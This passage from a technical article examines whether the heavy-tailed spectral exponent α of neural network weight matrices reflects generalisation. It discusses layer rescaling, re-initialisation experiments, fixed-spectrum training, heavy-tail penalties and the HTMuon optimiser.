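Altering a layer's spectrum and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes is a more direct test than correlating α with test accuracy. Longer training, stronger weight decay or a different architecture can change both α and accuracy, so a correlation between them doesn't show that α reflects anything a network does.

In a November 2026 paper, Mason-Williams and colleagues changed layer spectra by hand in several ways and concluded that α and similar measures are unrelated to performance. Their experiments show limits to what can be inferred from a spectrum, but provide little evidence about exponents below 2.

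### Rescaling a network without changing its output

The simplest intervention is the rescaling that changes a layer's largest eigenvalue but not its α. It works in networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply the first of two weight matrices by a positive number b and divide the second by b, every output stays the same:

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) = (W₂/b) · ReLU(bW₁x)

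The first layer's eigenvalues grow by a factor of b² and the second layer's shrink by the same factor, so any measure that depends on their size can take almost any value in either layer. Mason-Williams and colleagues adapted this argument from Laurent Dinh and colleagues, who used it in 2017 against measures of how flat the loss is around a trained network.

Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging a measure over the two layers leads to the same conclusion, but that is not true of every measure. The logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rises by 2 log b in the first layer and falls by 2 log b in the second, so its average doesn't change. The average of weighted α, which multiplies each logarithm by that layer's exponent, can change. For example, if the two exponents are 3 and 2, b is 10 and the logarithms are to base 10, it rises by 1.

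Rescaling single units instead of whole layers can change α, again without changing the network's outputs. Suppose a hidden layer has 512 ReLU units, and for each unit k, from 1 to 512, we divide its incoming weights and bias by k and multiply its outgoing weights by k. If the rows of the incoming weight matrix were originally of similar length and nearly perpendicular, its eigenvalues now fall off roughly as 1/k². The number of eigenvalues above λ is then proportional to λ^(−1/2), so their density falls as λ^(−3/2), and α is about 1.5.

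This network has a very heavy-tailed layer but makes the same predictions as before on both training data and new data. An exponent below 2 therefore doesn't mathematically imply overfitting. HT-SR's claim could still hold for networks produced by ordinary training, since there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce this pattern of scales.

### Replacing trained layers with random ones

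Mason-Williams and colleagues studied α itself using Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues' finding that some trained layers can be replaced with untrained ones without much loss in performance. Re-initialisation does this by restoring the exact weights the layer had before training. Re-randomisation instead draws new random weights from the distribution used to initialise the layer.

The researchers tried both on their 100 digit-recognition networks, which have five hidden layers of 512 units and averaged 96.8% test accuracy. They replaced one layer at a time and measured the network's accuracy and the layer's new α. The last column of the table gives the Spearman correlation between α and accuracy across all replacements of each layer. It comes from an earlier workshop paper, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2025), *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*.

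| Layer replaced | Accuracy change, starting weights (points) | Accuracy change, new random weights (points) | Correlation of α with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | −86.9 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −6.3 | −86.7 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −86.6 | −0.19 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −87.4 | −0.07 |
| 5 | −1.7 | −87.0 | −0.21 |
| 6 | −7.0 | −86.8 | 0.13 |

Restoring the starting weights of layers 3, 4 or 5 lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, although it often moved α from about 4 to far above 6. New random weights lowered accuracy to chance level, yet the layer's α was sometimes around 5, which is healthy by HT-SR's criteria.

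The difference between the two replacements probably arises because the other layers adapted during training to the replaced layer's starting weights. Giving the new random weights the signs of the starting weights, without changing their sizes, partly restored accuracy. No spectral measure could detect this match between layers. Randomly rotating a weight matrix leaves every eigenvalue unchanged but can ruin the network, because the next layer no longer receives the signals it was trained to use.

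The starting weights and the new random weights come from the same distribution, so their exponents do too, and α could not have distinguished the two replacements.

Re-initialisation also preserves the network's function only approximately. For layers 3 to 5, the altered networks gave the same answer as the originals on about 96% of test images. But the error rate rose from 3.2% to between 4.6% and 5.1%, and the average test loss rose by at least 0.3, so training those layers had clearly improved the network's performance.

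### The same test on larger models

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the test on four pretrained models. They didn't have these models' starting weights, so they replaced each layer with new random weights, ten times per layer. For the two language models, they measured accuracy on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Original accuracy | Original average α | Correlation of α with accuracy after replacement |
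|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.3% | 3.38 | 0.006 |
| ViT | 79.1% | 4.29 | −0.036 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 3.87 | −0.038 |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 4.01 | −0.134 |

Replacements with similar exponents had very different effects on accuracy. Replacing a ViT matrix that computes attention queries, keys and values gave an average α of 18 and left accuracy at 77.8%. Replacing the first layer of ResNet34 gave an average α of 14 and cut accuracy to 0.4%. One likely reason is that a transformer block adds its output to a copy of its input, so the signal can bypass a bad layer, whereas the whole signal has to pass through ResNet34's first layer.

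Both replacements were possible for the language model Pythia-1B because its starting weights are public. The original model had an accuracy of 47.7% and an average exponent α of 4.8. When one layer was returned to its starting weights, accuracy averaged between 33.3% and 42.7%, depending on the type of layer, and average exponents were between 22 and 29. New random weights gave nearly the same accuracies, from 32.2% to 42.4%. None of the replaced layers had an exponent between 2 and 6.

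Re-initialising one of Pythia-1B's 64 layers lowers its accuracy by 5 to 14 points. This is a substantial drop, so Pythia-1B is a poor example of what Mason-Williams and colleagues describe, which is that re-initialisation typically preserves accuracy.

### A replaced layer is an untrained layer

A defender of HT-SR can accept nearly all of these results. The theory associates an α above 6 with layers that have learned too little. A layer with random weights has learned nothing, so a high α describes it correctly. If the model still works, either the other layers have compensated or the layer never contributed much.

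This reply also explains the correlations near zero. Every layer in those comparisons was random, and a random layer has no power-law tail to measure. Differences in α between random draws are mostly fitting error and shouldn't predict anything. To test whether α tracks the quality of trained layers, the comparison would need layers trained to different degrees.

The average α over layers also remains reasonably reliable when one layer is changed. GPT-2 Large has 145 analysed layers, so moving one of them from an α of 4 to 23 raises the average by only 0.13, and replacing a typical layer did little harm to the model.

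The reply is weaker for random layers that look healthy. Mason-Williams and colleagues found exponents between 2 and 6 in about 17% of untrained 512 by 512 layers, so a user who looks only at α would often mistake such a layer for a trained one. Comparing the whole spectrum with the random baseline should catch most of these mistakes. HT-SR's developers don't appear to have published a response to the November paper, which is only a few weeks old.

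The main problem with using these experiments to test the claim about overfitting is that replacing a layer with a random one raises α, while the claim concerns layers with very low α. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured three types of layer under five common schemes for choosing starting weights, with 10,000 random draws for each combination. The lowest α among these 150,000 layers was 3.35, so random replacement will almost never produce a very heavy-tailed layer.

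### Starting from a very concentrated spectrum

Some of the networks the researchers trained from chosen starting spectra did have very low exponents. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, V the input directions and U the output directions. To make the spectra flatter or more concentrated, they raised the singular values of random layers to different powers, scaled so that the largest was 1. They trained digit classifiers from 41 spectra with ten random seeds each, for a total of 410 networks.

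Networks that started with an average α between about 1 and 3 never became accurate on test images, and their α stayed where it was. They probably failed because they could hardly learn, so this result may not support HT-SR's lower limit.

In the extreme case, each layer responds to a single input direction and produces a single output direction. At the start, one layer's output direction is unrelated to the next layer's input direction. In a space of 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.044. The signal shrinks by about this factor at each of the network's five junctions between layers, which leaves less than one five-millionth of it. Almost nothing about the image reaches the output, and the gradients are just as weak.

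An exponent that doesn't change during training suggests that the weights barely changed either. A network in this state has not learned its training data, let alone memorised it. In HT-SR's terms, this is closer to rank collapse than to overfitting. The failures also occurred at starting exponents near 3, so they are not evidence of a boundary at 2.

### Training with a fixed spectrum

Mason-Williams and colleagues then held the singular values fixed during training and let only the directions U and V change. They trained ten digit classifiers with exponents of 2–6 in every layer, ten with 10–12 and ten with 18–20. The three groups performed about equally well. The 18–20 group reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for ordinary networks. The researchers attribute this gap to the restriction on the singular values.

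They conclude that an α between 2 and 6 is not necessary for good performance. The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because they took the singular values from random starting weights. Large random matrices of the same shape have almost the same eigenvalues from one draw to the next, even when the fitted exponents are 5 and 19. All three groups may have had nearly identical spectra, with their fitted α values differing mainly because of fitting error. If so, we would expect them to perform equally well.

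The exponents were also far from the lower limit. In the 2–6 group, several layers averaged about 5. A more useful version of the experiment would construct spectra with exponents of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, keep the sum of the eigenvalues the same, and include some wrong labels to see which networks memorise them.

An appendix contains a stronger experiment. All the singular values started at 1, and training could change only some parts of each matrix. The table gives averages over ten runs. (An α of 100,000 has no meaning beyond showing that the singular values are practically equal.)

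| What training could change | Test accuracy | Average α after training |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| Output directions | 93.2% | about 100,000 |
| Input directions | 94.9% | about 100,000 |
| Both sets of directions | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| Output directions and singular values | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| Input directions and singular values | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| Everything | 97.5% | 34.5 |

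A network can evidently classify 95.5% of new digits correctly with a completely flat spectrum, and the setting with the lowest α was by far the least accurate. This is good evidence that networks can generalise without a heavy tail, at least on an easy task. The averages may hide differences between layers, since a single layer with a very large α could account for most of an average of 34.5.

The spectrum still had some effect. Letting the singular values change as well as the directions cut the error rate from 4.5% to 2.5%, a larger gain than the paper's discussion suggests. None of the seven settings had an average α close to 2.

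### Penalties that make tails heavier

Other researchers have pushed spectra in the opposite direction, in the hope that heavier tails would improve a network. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, added a penalty to the training loss. They tried four versions:

- The weighted α penalty adds each layer's weighted α to the loss.
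- The stable rank penalty rewards layers that concentrate their strength in few directions.
- The power-law prior treats a power-law spectrum as more plausible before training.
- The Fréchet prior does the same for a large top eigenvalue, using the distribution that random matrix theory predicts for heavy-tailed matrices.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The small network has three hidden layers, and KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

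| Method | Small network, KMNIST | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.19 | 54.97 | 92.65 |
| Weight decay | 89.44 | 55.56 | 93.15 |
| Weighted α | 89.60 | 55.72 | 93.04 |
| Stable rank | 89.48 | 55.82 | 93.19 |
| Power-law prior | 89.58 | 55.44 | 92.85 |
| Fréchet prior | 89.64 | 55.45 | 93.07 |

Every penalty beat training without one, but the advantage over ordinary weight decay was tiny. In ResNet18, only the stable rank penalty beat weight decay, by 0.04 points, which is less than the standard error of either result. The stable rank penalty also gave the best result for LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, at 73.63%.

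The weighted α penalty doesn't necessarily make tails heavier, because a network can reduce it by shrinking its weights, which leaves α unchanged. If the largest eigenvalue falls below 1, its logarithm becomes negative and a higher α lowers the penalty. Stable rank is a cleaner test because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. The stable rank results fit with the earlier finding that limiting stable rank reduces memorisation of random labels, and both suggest that some extra concentration can help.

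Xiao and colleagues warn that applying such penalties throughout training can over-regularise a network. They therefore also used versions that fade out after the early epochs or switch off once the tail is heavy enough. Their tables don't include the exponents the networks reached, so it is unknown whether any layer's exponent crossed 2.

### An optimiser that makes tails heavier

In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed the optimiser instead of the loss. They started from Muon, which developers have used to train large language models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2. Muon keeps a running average of a layer's gradients, called the momentum matrix, and sets all of the matrix's singular values to 1 before updating the weights. Every direction then gets an equally large update, including weak directions that may be mostly noise.

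HTMuon raises the singular values to a power p instead, usually 0.125. Singular values of 100 and 1 both become 1 under Muon, but become 1.78 and 1 under HTMuon. With p = 1 they would stay at 100 and 1, as in ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

Pang and colleagues also work out how p affects the tail of the update. If the k-th largest singular value of the momentum matrix is proportional to k^(−s), the matrix has α = 1 + 1/(2s), and the HTMuon update has

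α = 1 + 1/(2sp)

For s = 1, the momentum matrix has an exponent of 1.5 and the update has an exponent of 5. HTMuon's updates are therefore heavier-tailed than Muon's but much lighter-tailed than the gradients they come from.

The new optimiser gave consistent but mostly small improvements. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for language models and accuracy for image classifiers.

| Model and data | Muon | HTMuon |
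|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-60M, C4 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| LLaMA-135M, C4 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| LLaMA-350M, C4 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| LLaMA-1B, C4 | 14.33 | 14.17 |
| GPT-2 small, OpenWebText | 22.46 | 22.20 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 77.95% | 78.24% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 79.85% | 80.16% |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 71.02% | 71.16% |

(LLaMA-1B used HTMuon at every fifth step and Muon at the others, to save computation.)

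Most layers had a lower α with HTMuon than with Muon. To check whether heavier tails caused the gains, Pang and colleagues replaced the kth singular value of each update with k^(−0.25). By their formula, such an update has an exponent of 3. This gave a perplexity of 28.52 for LLaMA-60M and 21.65 for LLaMA-135M, better than Muon but worse than HTMuon. Heavier-tailed updates helped even with an arbitrary spectrum, but they may have helped by suppressing noisy directions, with the heavier tail in the weights only a side effect.

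Making the updates heavier-tailed helped only up to a point. GPT-2 small's perplexity was lowest at p = 0.125, then rose to 22.49 at p = 0.2, about the same as with Muon, and to 22.83 at p = 0.25. This resembles the lower limit in HT-SR's newer rule, but Pang and colleagues don't report exponents for these runs or say whether any layer's exponent fell below 2 in their other models.

Even if some did, the LLaMA runs would be a weak test of overfitting. They used between 1 and 9 billion tokens from C4, a much larger collection of web text, so the models rarely saw the same passage twice and had little opportunity to overfit. Repeating the comparison with many passes over a small dataset would show whether HTMuon's heavier tails become harmful when memorisation is easy.

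According to these results, the optimiser is another reason exponents from different published models are hard to compare. If a layer has an exponent of 1.9 in one model and 2.3 in another, the difference may come from how the optimiser treated weak directions rather than how much the layers memorised.
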